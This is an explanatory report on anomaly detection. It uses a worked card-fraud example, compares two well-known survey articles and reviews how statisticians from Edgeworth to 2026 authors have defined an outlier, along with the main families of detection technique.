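# Two reviews that teach anomaly detection, and the missing definition of an anomaly

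## What does an anomaly detector do, and what are the two reviews?

Anomaly detection means looking for observations that depart from what is expected. Banks use it to find stolen cards, network administrators to find break-ins, doctors to find tumours on scans, and engineers to find spacecraft faults in sensor readings. Statisticians have worked on the problem since the nineteenth century and usually call such an observation an outlier. Computer scientists tend to call it an anomaly, and in this report the two words mean the same thing.

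Many students now learn anomaly detection from two long survey articles. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) sorts techniques from many separate fields into families. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2021) tries to put classical statistics and modern deep learning into one mathematical scheme. Both articles assume a few ideas that a small example can introduce.

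### One card and one threshold

Chandola and colleagues illustrate the simplest kind of anomaly with one person's card payments, each described only by the amount spent. The same example, with invented figures, is enough to show every step of a detector.

The bank first collects the cardholder's past payments. Nobody has checked them one by one, but nearly all are surely genuine. They average €40, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of €10. The bank then needs a description of these payments. The simplest is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with that average and standard deviation.

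The curve gives every amount a density, meaning the probability per euro around that amount. At €40 the density is about 0.04 per euro, so roughly 4% of payments should fall in the one-euro band around €40. The density is 0.0054 at €60 and about 0.00000015 at €90. Unlike a probability, a density has a unit, so these figures would be a hundred times smaller if the bank counted in cents instead of euros.

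When a new payment arrives, the bank gives it an anomaly score, which is higher the more anomalous the payment looks. A common score is the negative logarithm of the density, which gives 3.2 for a €40 payment, 5.2 for €60, 15.7 for €90 and 651 for €400. The logarithm is only a convenience, since any formula that gives lower densities higher scores would rank the payments in the same order.

The last step is to set a threshold, the score above which the bank flags a payment. If the bank sets it at 5.2, it flags everything under €20 or over €60. It flags small payments too because the score depends only on density. A €2 payment, which this cardholder almost never makes, scores 10.4, well above the score of a €60 payment.

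### Counting the mistakes

To find out how good the detector is, the bank needs payments it already knows to be genuine or fraudulent. Suppose it gathers 10,000 genuine payments and 10 fraudulent ones from cardholders with these same habits. Six of the frauds are for amounts between €90 and €400. The other four are for €2, €65, €52 and €43.

With the threshold at 5.2, the detector flags 455 of the genuine payments if they follow the bell curve. Its false alarm rate, the share of normal observations that it flags, is then 4.55%. It catches eight of the ten frauds but misses the €52 and €43 ones, so its miss rate, the share of anomalies that it fails to flag, is 20%. Precision is the share of flagged observations that are anomalies. Eight of the 463 flagged payments are frauds, so the precision is 1.7%.

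Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other:

| Threshold (score) | Amounts not flagged | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | €30 to €50 | 31.7% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 5.2 | €20 to €60 | 4.55% | 20% | 1.7% |
| 7.7 | €10 to €70 | 0.27% | 30% | 21% |

Researchers often want to compare detectors without depending on a threshold, and they usually use the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal observation. In the example, the €2 fraud and the six large ones score higher than practically every genuine payment. The €65 fraud scores higher than about 99% of them, the €52 fraud higher than 77%, and the €43 fraud higher than only 24%. The AUC is the average over all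 ten frauds, which is 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same detector therefore has an AUC of 90% but a precision of only 1.7% at the middle threshold. Both figures are correct, but the AUC is based on comparing one fraud with one genuine payment, so it doesn't reflect how many more genuine payments there are. Ruff and colleagues warn that the AUC can look too optimistic when anomalies are very scarce. When it is unclear which kind of error matters more, they advise also reporting a measure based on precision.

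Fraud is even rarer among real card payments than in the invented test. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, about 17.06 million of the 111.05 billion payments made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area were fraudulent. That is 0.015%, or one in about 6,500, not counting any attempts that banks blocked. At that rate, a million payments would include roughly 150 frauds. With the middle threshold, the bank would catch 120 of them and wrongly flag some 45,500 genuine payments, so only one alarm in 380 would be for a fraud. Even with the highest threshold in the table, only about one in 27 would be.

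Real fraud also doesn't always stand out by its amount. The EBA and ECB put the average fraudulent card payment at €76, compared with about €36 for card payments in general. A €76 payment would look odd on the card of someone as regular as the invented cardholder, but not on the card of someone who shops for a family of five. The two institutions suggest that thieves may keep amounts low to avoid detection or the extra identity checks that larger payments can trigger.

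The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. Ruff and colleagues give two examples from bank fraud detection. If analysts can investigate only a limited number of alarms a day, the bank should focus on how many of those top-ranked alarms are real. If an alarm automatically blocks the card, every false alarm angers a customer, so the bank should cap false alarms and catch as much fraud as it can under that cap. In medicine, it is often better to accept more false alarms, because a missed disease usually does far more harm than a second test.

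### Why detectors learn from normal data

The bank in the example used frauds to test its detector but not to train it. This may seem wasteful, since another approach is to collect both frauds and genuine payments and train a program to tell them apart.

Sometimes that works, and card companies are better placed than most because they hold labelled records, as Chandola and colleagues note. Elsewhere, examples of anomalies are hard to get. In air traffic safety, for instance, an anomaly may be a catastrophe, and catastrophes are rare. A human expert usually has to label the data by hand, and that expert may be a pathologist or an aerospace engineer whose time is expensive.

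Variety is a more fundamental obstacle than cost. Genuine payments resemble one another, but a payment can be fraudulent in any number of ways, including some that no thief has tried yet. A program trained on last year's frauds may therefore miss new kinds. Ruff and colleagues argue more generally that, because anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly, a set of labelled anomalies rarely represents all of them. They add that even a few labelled anomalies can improve a detector a good deal, so such examples are worth using but should not be relied on.

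Learning from normal data also has a weakness, because the data are only mostly normal. Suppose the bank fits its curve to 101 past payments, and one of them is a €400 fraud that nobody noticed. The average rises only from €40 to about €44, but the standard deviation rises from €10 to €37. If the bank flags payments more than two standard deviations from the average, as the middle threshold did, the upper limit rises from €60 to about €118, and the €90 fraud now passes. Statisticians have developed robust methods for this problem, which limit the influence of a few extreme values.

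The two reviews use the term "semi-supervised" differently. Chandola and colleagues use it for training only on data labelled as normal. Ruff and colleagues find that usage confusing and keep the term for training on a mixture of unlabelled data and a few labelled examples, which may be normal or anomalous.

### Features, kernels and neural networks

So far the detector has used only the amount of each payment, though the bank's record also holds the time, place and shop. A detector's feature map is the function that turns raw data into the quantities the detector compares, and choosing it can matter more than choosing the threshold. To catch the €43 fraud by its amount, the bank would also have to flag about three quarters of genuine payments. If the feature map also included the distance from the cardholder's home, and the thief was on another continent, the same payment might stand out.

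A person can write the feature map by hand if there are only a few well-understood quantities. Another option is to choose a kernel, a function that takes two observations and returns a number for how similar they are. A Gaussian kernel, a common choice named after its shape, could give a similarity of 0.61 for two payments €10 apart and almost zero for two payments €50 apart. The bank can estimate the density at a new payment by averaging its similarity to all the past ones and rescaling the result. The estimated density need not be bell-shaped, and could have one peak for coffees and another for the weekly shop. Using a kernel of the kind these methods use is mathematically equivalent to comparing observations after applying some feature map, often one with a huge number of features, which the computer never has to write out.

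Neither approach handles photographs or text easily, because a single pixel or letter means little by itself. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes them through a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights, so the network learns its feature map from data. The title of Ruff and colleagues' review uses "deep" for methods that learn the feature map with a many-layered network, and "shallow", which is not a criticism, for methods that fix it in advance, including kernel methods.

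### The two reviews

Varun Chandola, Arindam Banerjee and Vipin Kumar, all then at the University of Minnesota, published their 58-page survey in *ACM Computing Surveys* in July 2009. Most earlier surveys had kept to one application or one research field. Chandola and colleagues cover six families of technique, based on classification, nearest neighbours, clustering, statistics, information theory and spectral methods (which look for a few combinations of variables that capture most of the variation in the data). They also cover applications, from network intrusion and insurance fraud to industrial damage and sensor networks. For each family of technique, they state the assumption that separates normal from anomalous data, and offer it as a guideline for judging whether the technique suits a given domain. They seem to be writing for readers who have data and a problem and want to know which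 tools might fit, and the first fifteen pages contain no equations.

The 2021 review is by Lukas Ruff, Jacob Kauffmann, Robert Vandermeulen, Grégoire Montavon, Wojciech Samek, Marius Kloft, Thomas Dietterich and Klaus-Robert Müller. They posted it in September 2020, and the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal, published the 40-page paper in May 2021. By then deep learning had produced many new detectors, mostly for images and text, and their links to older methods were often unclear. The review groups this work under three headings. Probabilistic models estimate the density, as the bank did. One-class classification draws a boundary around the normal data without estimating the density first. Reconstruction methods compress an observation, rebuild it and flag it if the rebuilt version is poor. The review also tests nine detectors on two sets of images and works through two practical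 examples. It is for readers who already know some machine learning, and those who don't know probability and optimisation will struggle early on.

The two articles differ on what an anomaly is. Chandola and colleagues describe anomalies as patterns that do not conform to a "well defined notion of normal behavior", and leave whoever sets the problem to define that notion, because a fluctuation that would worry a doctor in a patient's temperature is normal in a share price. They conclude that most techniques "solve a specific formulation of the problem" rather than the general one. This is sensible advice for someone choosing a tool, but it gives no general test for whether an observation is an anomaly.

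Ruff and colleagues do propose a test. They call the probability distribution that normal observations follow the law of normality, and they count an observation as an anomaly if the density of that distribution at that point is at or below a chosen threshold. In the card example with the middle threshold, the €2 and €400 frauds are anomalies under this test, but so are 455 genuine payments, and the €43 fraud is normal.

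## Why is there no agreed definition of an outlier in statistics?

Statisticians had been defining outliers for more than a century before Chandola and colleagues left the definition to their readers. The statisticians' definitions sound similar, describing an outlier as a value that looks out of place among the others. But applying such a definition also requires deciding which other values to compare it with, who judges whether it looks out of place, whether it must have a different cause or only look strange, and how far out it must be. Each author answered some of these questions and left the rest to whoever has the data.

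### Edgeworth's suspicious sums

The economist and statistician Francis Edgeworth gave an early definition in *On Discordant Observations* (1887). He called observations discordant if they "present the appearance of differing in respect of their law of frequency" from the rest. A law of frequency is a probability distribution, so the question is whether the odd value comes from the same distribution as the others, which the observer can judge only by how the values look.

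Astronomers in Edgeworth's time had several competing rules for throwing out bad measurements. Edgeworth thought the rules disagreed because each suited a different assumption about how bad measurements arise, and he constructed three series of numbers to show it. Each number in the first two series was the sum of ten random digits. Such sums average 45 and can't exceed 90.

In the first series, the only possible mistake is to add or subtract 100. The numbers are 45, 23, 31, 50, 42, 45 and 136. The 136 must be a mistake, and the 23 must be genuine, even though the odds against such a low sum were about 100 to 1. In the second series, the person recording the sums occasionally writes down the sum or difference of two of them instead. The numbers are 50, 54, 41, 73, 46, 38 and 49. Nobody can be sure whether the 73 is genuine, because a mistake could have produced it and the odds against it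 arising by chance were about 250 to 1.

The third series contains no mistakes. Each value is ten times the average of a set of random digits, and the sets range in size from one digit to a hundred. The values are 31, 45, 43, 100, 43, 47.5 and 100. Each 100 comes from a single digit, so it is imprecise rather than wrong. Edgeworth would prefer to keep such values and give them less weight.

So whether to reject a number depends on what could have gone wrong, and a statistician can't learn that from the numbers alone. Edgeworth left it to "the practical reader" to judge how likely each of the three situations was.

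Edgeworth also saw that how surprising a value is depends on how many values someone has looked through. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan had noticed that the digit 7 appears unusually rarely in the first 608 digits of π, with odds of about 45 to 1 against this happening by chance. But De Morgan had picked out 7 because it was the most unusual of the ten digits. Edgeworth allowed for this and reduced the odds to about 5 to 1.

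*How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) makes the same point with a Gaussian distribution. A single value has a 0.135% chance of lying three or more standard deviations above the average, but the largest of 40 values has a 5.3% chance, and the largest of 100 has a 12.6% chance.

### Grubbs and the choice of a cut-off

Frank Grubbs, of the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, developed a standard test for outliers. In *Sample Criteria for Testing Outlying Observations* (1950), he worked out how far the largest value in a Gaussian sample is likely to lie from the average by chance. The usual form of the test divides the suspect value's distance from the sample average by the sample's standard deviation and compares the result with a table.

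The definition people usually quote comes from a 1969 paper by Grubbs. *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples* (Grubbs, 1974) repeats it: an outlier "appears to deviate markedly from other members of the sample in which it occurs". This definition specifies what the observation is compared with, but not why it deviates. Grubbs allows that an outlier may be an extreme but genuine result, which the experimenter should keep, or the product of a blunder. He says that experimenters should discard an observation they know came from a blunder, without testing it, even if it looks normal.

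The experimenter decides what counts as "markedly" by choosing a significance level, which is the risk of flagging an observation when the whole sample is sound. Grubbs notes that the usual recommendation is a low level, such as 1%, but uses 5% in most of the examples.

The choice of confidence level can determine whether a reading counts as an outlier, as a simpler test by the statistician Wilfrid Dixon shows. Dixon's test divides the gap between the suspect value and its nearest neighbour by the range of the whole sample. The value is an outlier if this ratio exceeds a critical value, which for ten readings is 0.412 at the 90% confidence level and 0.466 at the 95% level. Take ten readings in which the lowest is 0.167, the next is 0.177 and the highest is 0.189. The gap is 0.010 and the range is 0.022, so the ratio is 0.455. The reading of 0.167 is therefore an outlier for a chemist who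 accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm, but not for one who accepts only 5%.

Whether a value counts as an outlier also depends on the test. Grubbs gives ten measurements of the breaking strength of copper wire, in pounds: 568, 570, 570, 570, 572, 572, 572, 578, 584 and 596. The highest is 2.39 standard deviations above the average. By Grubbs's test, it is an outlier at the 5% level, where the critical value is 2.18, but not at the 1% level, where it is 2.41. By a variant of Dixon's test, it is not an outlier even at the 5% level, because the test statistic is 0.462 and the critical value is 0.477.

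Statisticians have long disagreed about which values in one famous data set are outliers. In 1846 a Lieutenant Herndon made 15 measurements of the apparent size of Venus, and two of them, with errors of −1.40 and +1.01, look out of line. The astronomer William Chauvenet's rule rejected the −1.40 measurement. Edgeworth would have kept it, because an average and a spread calculated from only 15 readings are uncertain. Grubbs's test rejects it at the 5% level but, by Grubbs's own table, not at the 1% level, and keeps the +1.01 measurement. A later test by Gary Tietjen and Roger Moore, designed for suspected outliers at both ends of the data, rejects both measurements at the 5% level, and Grubbs leaned towards accepting that result.

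All these verdicts also depend on the assumption that the observations that aren't outliers follow a normal distribution. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that if they don't, Grubbs's test may report an outlier because of the distribution's shape rather than because an outlier is present.

### One outlier or four?

Most papers still quote two definitions from around 1980. In a 1978 textbook, Vic Barnett and Toby Lewis defined an outlier as an observation, or a subset of observations, that "appears to be inconsistent with the remainder of that set of data". Mentioning subsets improves on Grubbs's definition, since outliers can come in groups. But Barnett and Lewis don't specify what counts as inconsistent, and "appears" again implies that somebody is looking.

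Hawkins (1980) reintroduced cause into the definition, calling a value an outlier if it lies far enough from the others to "arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism". This "intuitive definition" requires only that someone suspect a different mechanism, not that there actually be one. The analyst again has to decide how much deviation should arouse suspicion.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin show how the definitions can give different results, using an invented sample of 20 measurements. Nineteen lie between 7.36 and 7.92, and the other is 17.64, which everyone would call an outlier. Suppose an investigation then finds that someone had set the instrument wrongly for four of the measurements, including that one. The other three look ordinary. The sample still has one outlier under Barnett and Lewis's definition, or Hawkins's. It has four under a definition that Richard Beckman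 and Dennis Cook proposed in 1983, which also includes any observation that doesn't come from the distribution the investigator meant to study.

The €43 fraud in the card example is the same kind of case. Beckman and Cook would call it an outlier, but Hawkins would not, because the amount isn't suspicious. Beckman and Cook's definition is arguably closer to what a bank cares about, but nobody can apply it from the data alone. Even a very different mechanism can produce many values that look ordinary. Iglewicz and Hoaglin consider a faulty source with the same average as the sound one but five times its standard deviation. About 45% of the faulty values still lie within three of the sound source's standard deviations from the average, so a common rule of thumb would not flag them.

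If an outlier is a value that looks surprising, then whether a value is an outlier depends on who is looking. Lewis had tested this two years before the textbook. Collett and Lewis (1976), in *The Subjective Nature of Outlier Rejection Procedures*, found that people differed in which values surprised them, and that the same person judged differently on different occasions. As Iglewicz and Hoaglin describe the experiment, college students looked at samples of nine random values plus one planted outlier. The students were much better at spotting the outlier when the numbers were in order of size. They were also more likely to call the largest value an outlier when the data were more spread out, apparently because they looked at the gap between the two largest numbers rather than the overall spread.

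Collett and Lewis also concluded that the significance level of a formal outlier test loses its usual meaning when people run the test only after noticing an unusual-looking value, as they often do. A 5% level means that the test wrongly flags something in 5% of sound samples, provided that the analyst tests every sample. Grubbs acknowledged in a note that, strictly speaking, the test should be run on all samples.

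### How two outliers can hide each other

Suppose everyone could agree on the comparison set and the cut-off. A detector could still miss an obvious outlier, because outliers distort the average and the spread, as the unnoticed €400 fraud did in the card example. Consider these seven readings:

10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 50, 51

Most people would say that the last two don't belong. But those two readings pull the average up to 23, which is far from every reading, and raise the standard deviation to 18.8. The reading of 51 is then only (51 − 23) / 18.8 = 1.5 standard deviations from the average. This is well below 1.94, the 5% critical value for seven readings, so Grubbs's test doesn't flag it.

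Without the 50, the average of the other six readings falls to 18.5 and the standard deviation to 16.0. The 51 then scores 2.03, which is significant even at the 0.1% level. Each of the two large readings keeps the test from detecting the other, an effect statisticians call masking. Dixon's test does even worse on the seven readings. The gap between 51 and its nearest neighbour is 1 and the range is 41, so the ratio is 0.02, but it would need to exceed 0.51 for 51 to count as an outlier even at the 90% level.

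A popular rule of thumb flags any value more than three standard deviations from the average. It could not have flagged any of the seven readings here, whatever they were. In a sample of n values, no value can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the average, which is 2.27 for seven values. The rule can flag a value only if the sample has at least 11.

One remedy is to measure from the median, the middle value when the readings are in order, which here is 13. The spread is then the median distance from 13. The distances are 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 37 and 38, so their median is 2. Multiplying by 1.483 makes this figure comparable to a standard deviation for Gaussian data, and gives 2.97. The reading of 51 now scores (51 − 13) / 2.97 = 12.8, and 50 scores 12.5. Both are above 3.5, the threshold Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest for flagging a reading.

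This works because the median hardly moves when a few readings become extreme. But it assumes that most of the readings are sound. If a faulty instrument had produced five of the seven, the same calculation would flag the two good ones. The cut-off of 3.5 is a compromise. In Iglewicz and Hoaglin's simulations of ten Gaussian values, a cut-off of 3.41 gave a false-label rate of 10%, and a cut-off of 4.19 gave 5%.

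Another remedy is to test for several outliers at once. In the example, 50 and 51 account for 99.5% of the squared deviation, so a test for two large outliers would detect them, but someone must first suspect that there are two. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* describes a test of "exactly one outlier" against none, and recommends other tests if there may be more. Of those, Tietjen and Moore's requires the exact number of suspected outliers in advance, while another requires an upper limit.

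Masking is also a reason not to judge a test by its false alarms alone. Pearson and Chandra Sekar warned in *A Criterion for the Rejection of Outlying Observations* (1936) that controlling false alarms doesn't by itself give the experimenter an efficient tool.

### Four proposals from 2026

Statisticians are still proposing definitions. Laurie Davies and Ursula Gather set out one approach in 1993. The analyst chooses a reference distribution for the sound data and calls an observation an outlier if it falls in a region where observations from that distribution seldom fall. Costa and Hennig (2026), in *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data*, use a Gaussian as the reference but don't assume that the data are Gaussian. They use it to calibrate distance, so an outlier is an observation further from the centre than one would expect if the data were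 Gaussian.

Davies and Gather also proposed adjusting the region for the number of observations, so that a whole sample of sound data has only a small chance, say 5%, of containing any outlier. In the card example, the upper cut-off would then be about €60 for a single payment and about €75 for a batch of 100. A €65 payment would be an outlier on its own but not as part of the batch.

This makes the comparison set and the cut-off explicit, which improves on "appears inconsistent". The analyst still has to choose a suitable reference, and Costa and Hennig say when theirs is unsuitable. If the data form two clusters, for instance, a researcher may want to flag a value between them, even though it may be close to the overall average. Costa and Hennig also model ratings on an ordered scale, such as one to five stars, as if a hidden Gaussian quantity lay behind each rating, but they admit that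 no amount of data on one rating variable could reveal the shape of that quantity's distribution.

In *When lookout sees crackle*, Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner (2026) note that there is "no broadly accepted definition for an anomaly" and give their own. They call an observation an anomaly if less than a chosen share α of random draws from the distribution would land where the density is equal to or lower than the observation's. A value in the empty space between two clusters has a low density, so it can count as an anomaly even if it equals the average.

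Under the bank's bell curve, 4.55% of genuine payments fall where the density is no higher than at €60, and 0.014% fall where it is no higher than at €2. With α at 1%, the €2 payment is an anomaly and the €60 payment is not. These percentages stay the same if the bank counts in cents, but a threshold on the density itself, as in the 2021 review, would have to change. A fixed α also leads to false alarms. Hyndman and colleagues point out that their method should flag a share α of the observations even if none of them are anomalies.

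The definition also requires a density, which in practice has to be estimated. Hyndman and colleagues use kernels, and the result depends on the kernel's width. A kernel that is too narrow gives every observation its own small peak, while one that is too wide fills in the gap between clusters. An earlier version of their method chose the width from the largest jump in the distances at which neighbouring points join into groups. Anomalies can alter that jump, so they could affect the standard used to detect them, much as in the seven readings. The 2026 version uses a high percentile of those distances instead.

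Iannaccio and Vichi (2026), in *Nonparametric framework for the definition, adaptive detection and probabilistic interpretation of outliers*, define an outlier without estimating a density. They score each observation's isolation by adding up the squared distances to some of its nearest neighbours, and call an observation an outlier if its score is at least √(1/α − 1) standard deviations above the average score. This threshold comes from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can exceed its average by a given number of standard deviations, whatever the shape of its distribution. Making no assumption about the shape leaves the method much less sensitive. At an α of 5%, the threshold is 4.36 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.64 if the scores were known to be Gaussian.

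To prevent masking, Iannaccio and Vichi leave out scores above the threshold when they calculate the average and standard deviation. This seems sensible, but it probably weakens the guarantee about false alarms, because the inequality uses the average and spread of all sound scores, including the high ones.

Their definition also depends on how distance is measured and how many neighbours are included. In the seven readings, the nearest neighbour of 51 is 50, one unit away, which is the same spacing as among the low readings. The second nearest is 14, which is 37 units away. A detector that used only the nearest neighbour would not flag 51, but one that used the two nearest would. Iannaccio and Vichi follow a convention that gives ten neighbours for a sample of 100, and they leave the best number to other work. With ten neighbours, a tight group of 11 anomalies would look no more isolated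 than any other tight group.

These three proposals replace a vague word with a number, but none of them takes account of whether anyone would care about the result. Astronomers have had to consider this. The SNAD team searches sky surveys for unusual objects, and Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues (2026), in *SNAD*, give "outlier" and "anomaly" different meanings. An outlier is anything that an algorithm gives a high score. An anomaly is an object of scientific interest, which may be something no theory predicted, something predicted but not yet confirmed, or a rare example of a known type. In one of the team's studies, 68% of the outliers they examined came from faults in the images or the processing.

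By this definition, whether something is an anomaly depends on the expert and on the task. A supernova specialist may overlook an oddity in a pulsating star that a specialist in such stars would notice at once. Image faults are usually a nuisance, but the team searched for them as anomalies when it wanted examples for training a filter.

Pruzhinskaya and colleagues therefore have experts judge the top-ranked objects, and the algorithm uses those judgments to adjust its ranking. This brings the detector closer to what people want, but nobody can apply the resulting definition without an expert. The scores also still determine which objects the experts see. In a search for supernovae, the team inspected 2,100 outliers from about 26.5 million light curves (records of an object's brightness over time) and found 104 objects that looked like supernovae, but they would most likely never have looked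 at an interesting object with an ordinary score.

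## How does the 2009 survey teach the subject without a general definition?

Chandola and colleagues do define an anomaly, but they rely on the definition very little. If an anomaly is a pattern that doesn't conform to expected normal behaviour, the obvious method is to mark out a region of normal behaviour and flag everything outside it. They then give six reasons why this is hard:

- No one can easily draw a region that includes every kind of normal behaviour, and observations near its edge may fall on the wrong side.
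- Thieves and hackers adapt so that what they do looks normal.
- Normal behaviour changes, so a region drawn today may not fit next year's data.
- Different fields care about different deviations, as with body temperatures and share prices.
- Labelled examples are scarce.
- The data often contain noise that resembles the anomalies.

Some of these obstacles are practical. More money would buy more labels, for instance. But no amount of data would be enough to determine which deviations matter, because that depends on what people want to find. So does what counts as noise, which Chandola and colleagues define as something in the data that doesn't interest the analyst. The SNAD astronomers usually treated image faults as noise, but once searched for them.

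Chandola and colleagues divide anomaly detection into narrower problems, which they call formulations, instead of fixing the definition. They treat each technique as the solution to one formulation and ask what must be true of the data for the technique to work.

### What fixes a formulation

Four things mainly fix a formulation: the kind of data, the type of anomaly, the labels available and the form of the output.

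The data may be numbers or categories, with one or more variables per observation. Sometimes the analyst has only a table of distances between observations, which rules out many statistical and classification techniques because they need the original values. Observations may also be related to one another, as in a sequence of events, a map or a network, but most techniques assume they aren't.

The available labels determine how a detector can learn. Chandola and colleagues leave out supervised techniques, which need labelled examples of both normal and anomalous data. They cover techniques that train on normal data alone, and techniques that use no labels and must assume that normal observations far outnumber anomalies.

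The detector may output a score, as in the card example, or only a label of normal or anomalous. With labels, the analyst has no threshold to move and can only adjust the detector's settings and see how the labels change.

These choices matter because a technique that suits one of the survey's applications may be useless in another, although both involve finding anomalies. Engineers who monitor a spacecraft need a technique that trains on normal data alone, because a serious fault would mean an accident, which is hard to model in advance. A card company has labelled examples of fraud, but it has to catch new fraud while the payment is happening.

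### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

A point anomaly is a single observation that is unusual compared with the rest of the data, like the €400 payment in the card example. Most research is about this type.

A contextual anomaly is unusual in one context but normal in another. In the survey's example, someone spends $100 a week on shopping, except in Christmas week, when the bill reaches $1,000, so a $1,000 bill in July is a contextual anomaly. A temperature of 35°F may be normal for a place in winter but anomalous in summer. Chandola and colleagues separate the variables that define the context (the date in both examples) from those that describe the behaviour (the amount spent or the temperature).

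A detector that uses only the amount can't handle the shopping example, because it has to flag both $1,000 bills or neither. One remedy is to divide the data by context and look for point anomalies within each part, so that the detector compares the July bill only with bills from other ordinary weeks. Another is to predict the behaviour from the context, for example the temperature from the month, and flag large errors.

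The more precisely an analyst defines the context, the fewer observations there are to compare within it. Three years of shopping contain about 153 ordinary weeks but only three Christmas weeks, which is very little to learn from. Some problems also have no obvious context.

A collective anomaly is a group of related observations that is unusual together, though each member may be normal alone. The survey's example is a computer log in which the events buffer-overflow, ssh and ftp occur together. A buffer overflow can let an attacker take control of a program, ssh opens a session on another computer, and ftp copies files. Together they suggest that someone has broken in and is copying data out, but Chandola and colleagues count the same events as normal when they appear elsewhere in the log. The printed log mistakenly puts ssh before buffer-overflow, and the order matters because it is part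 of what makes a sequence suspicious. Another example is a heart trace in which an ordinary low value lasts for too long.

An anomaly's type can depend on which variables the detector uses. If the detector includes the date, the July bill becomes a point anomaly with a rare combination of date and amount. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2021) treats contextual anomalies as a special case of anomalies that involve several variables. Other anomalies that involve several variables are a ten-year-old who is 180 cm tall and a dog recorded as male, a puppy and pregnant.

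Foorthuis (2020), in *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies*, also objects that the three types are too abstract, follow no explicit principle and depend on the analyst's choice of context. Foorthuis instead proposes nine basic types and 63 subtypes, defined only by properties of the data. They distinguish, for instance, numbers from categories, one variable from several, and single cases from groups. A researcher could use this more precise typology to state exactly what a detector can find, but it doesn't remove the analyst's choices. Foorthuis accepts that a case can be deviant in one set of variables and normal in another. For example, the July bill would look the same as the Christmas one if the date weren't recorded.

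The three types are still in use, especially for time series, though researchers don't always agree on what they mean. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) cites one paper that defines contextual anomalies as short runs of neighbouring points and another that defines them as seasonal points. According to *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025), some researchers merge contextual and collective anomalies, since both depend on what happens at nearby times. Knowing the type is also not enough to choose a detector, since *MSAD* (2025) reports that the most accurate model differs between time series even when the anomalies are of the same type.

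### Six families and their assumptions

The main part of the survey covers six families of technique. For each, Chandola and colleagues state an assumption, describe a basic technique, present other techniques as variations on it, and list strengths and weaknesses.

| Family | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Classification | Some classifier can separate normal from anomalous observations using the chosen features |
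| Nearest neighbour | Normal observations have close neighbours, and anomalies are far from theirs |
| Clustering | Normal observations belong to a cluster, or lie near the centre of one, or belong to a large and dense one |
| Statistical | Normal observations fall where a probability model gives high probability, and anomalies where it gives low probability |
| Information-theoretic | Anomalies make the information in the data set less regular |
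| Spectral | Normal and anomalous observations look different once a few combinations of variables replace the original ones |

**Classification** assumes that the features contain enough information to distinguish normal data from anomalies. If the training data contain several labelled kinds of normal behaviour, the detector learns to recognise each kind and flags whatever fits none of them. If there is only one kind, it learns a boundary around the normal data. A one-class support vector machine, for example, uses a kernel, which allows a curved boundary. The assumption fails when the features lack the necessary information, as with the €43 fraud in the card example.

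**Nearest neighbour.** The basic technique scores each observation by its distance to its kth nearest neighbour, where the analyst chooses k. This works badly if some normal regions are much denser than others. Take these 11 values:

10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3, 10.4, 13, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70

The 13 looks out of place beside the tight group on its left. But the basic technique with k = 2 ranks it as more normal than all five values in the loose group on the right, because its second-nearest neighbour is only 2.7 away, while theirs are at least 5 away.

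The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects this by comparing the density around an observation with the density around its neighbours. In the simplified form that Chandola and colleagues describe, local density is k divided by the size of the region that reaches the kth neighbour. For the 13, that is 2 / 5.4, or 0.37 per unit. Its two nearest neighbours, 10.4 and 10.3, have densities of 5 and 10, which average 7.5. The LOF of the 13 is therefore 7.5 / 0.37, or about 20, and no other value has an LOF above 2.

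LOF still fails if anomalies have enough close neighbours of their own. Both techniques are slow in their basic form because they compare every pair of observations, and a million payments make about 500 billion pairs. They also depend on a good measure of distance, which is hard to define for data such as networks. With many variables, distances may no longer distinguish anomalies from normal observations.

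**Clustering.** A clustering algorithm sorts similar observations into groups. The survey gives three alternative assumptions for detecting anomalies this way, and they can lead to opposite results. Suppose a thief makes 30 payments of exactly €87, and the algorithm puts them in a cluster of their own. A detector that flags only observations outside every cluster would treat them as normal. So would a detector that measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre, because that distance is zero. A detector that flags small clusters would catch all 30. Choosing "a clustering method" therefore doesn't settle what counts as an anomaly. Some algorithms also force every observation into a cluster, and with those the first detector would never flag anything.

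The bank's detector used the basic technique of the **statistical** family. The probability model may have a fixed form, like the bank's bell curve, or take its shape from the data, as a histogram does.

One simple rule, based on the box plot, takes the range that contains the middle half of the data and flags any point that lies beyond either end by more than 1.5 times the width of that range. Chandola and colleagues call this equivalent to the three-standard-deviation rule for Gaussian data. By their figures, however, 0.7% of observations fall outside the box plot's limits and 0.3% fall outside three standard deviations, so the box plot rule would raise more than twice as many false alarms.

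Statistical techniques fail if the data don't follow the chosen model, which is common when there are many variables. The width of a histogram's bars raises the same problem as the width of a kernel. If the bars are too narrow, many normal observations fall in empty ones, and if they are too wide, anomalies share a bar with normal data. A detector that uses a separate histogram for each variable also can't find unusual combinations of common values. It would miss the $1,000 bill in July if it had seen enough $1,000 bills and enough purchases in July.

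**Information-theoretic techniques** look for a small set of observations whose removal makes the rest much simpler to describe. For example, a log might alternate between "open" and "close" 500 times, with a single "error" somewhere in the middle. Without the error, a short phrase describes the whole log. Removing any other entry doesn't help. A program can measure simplicity by the size of the compressed file.

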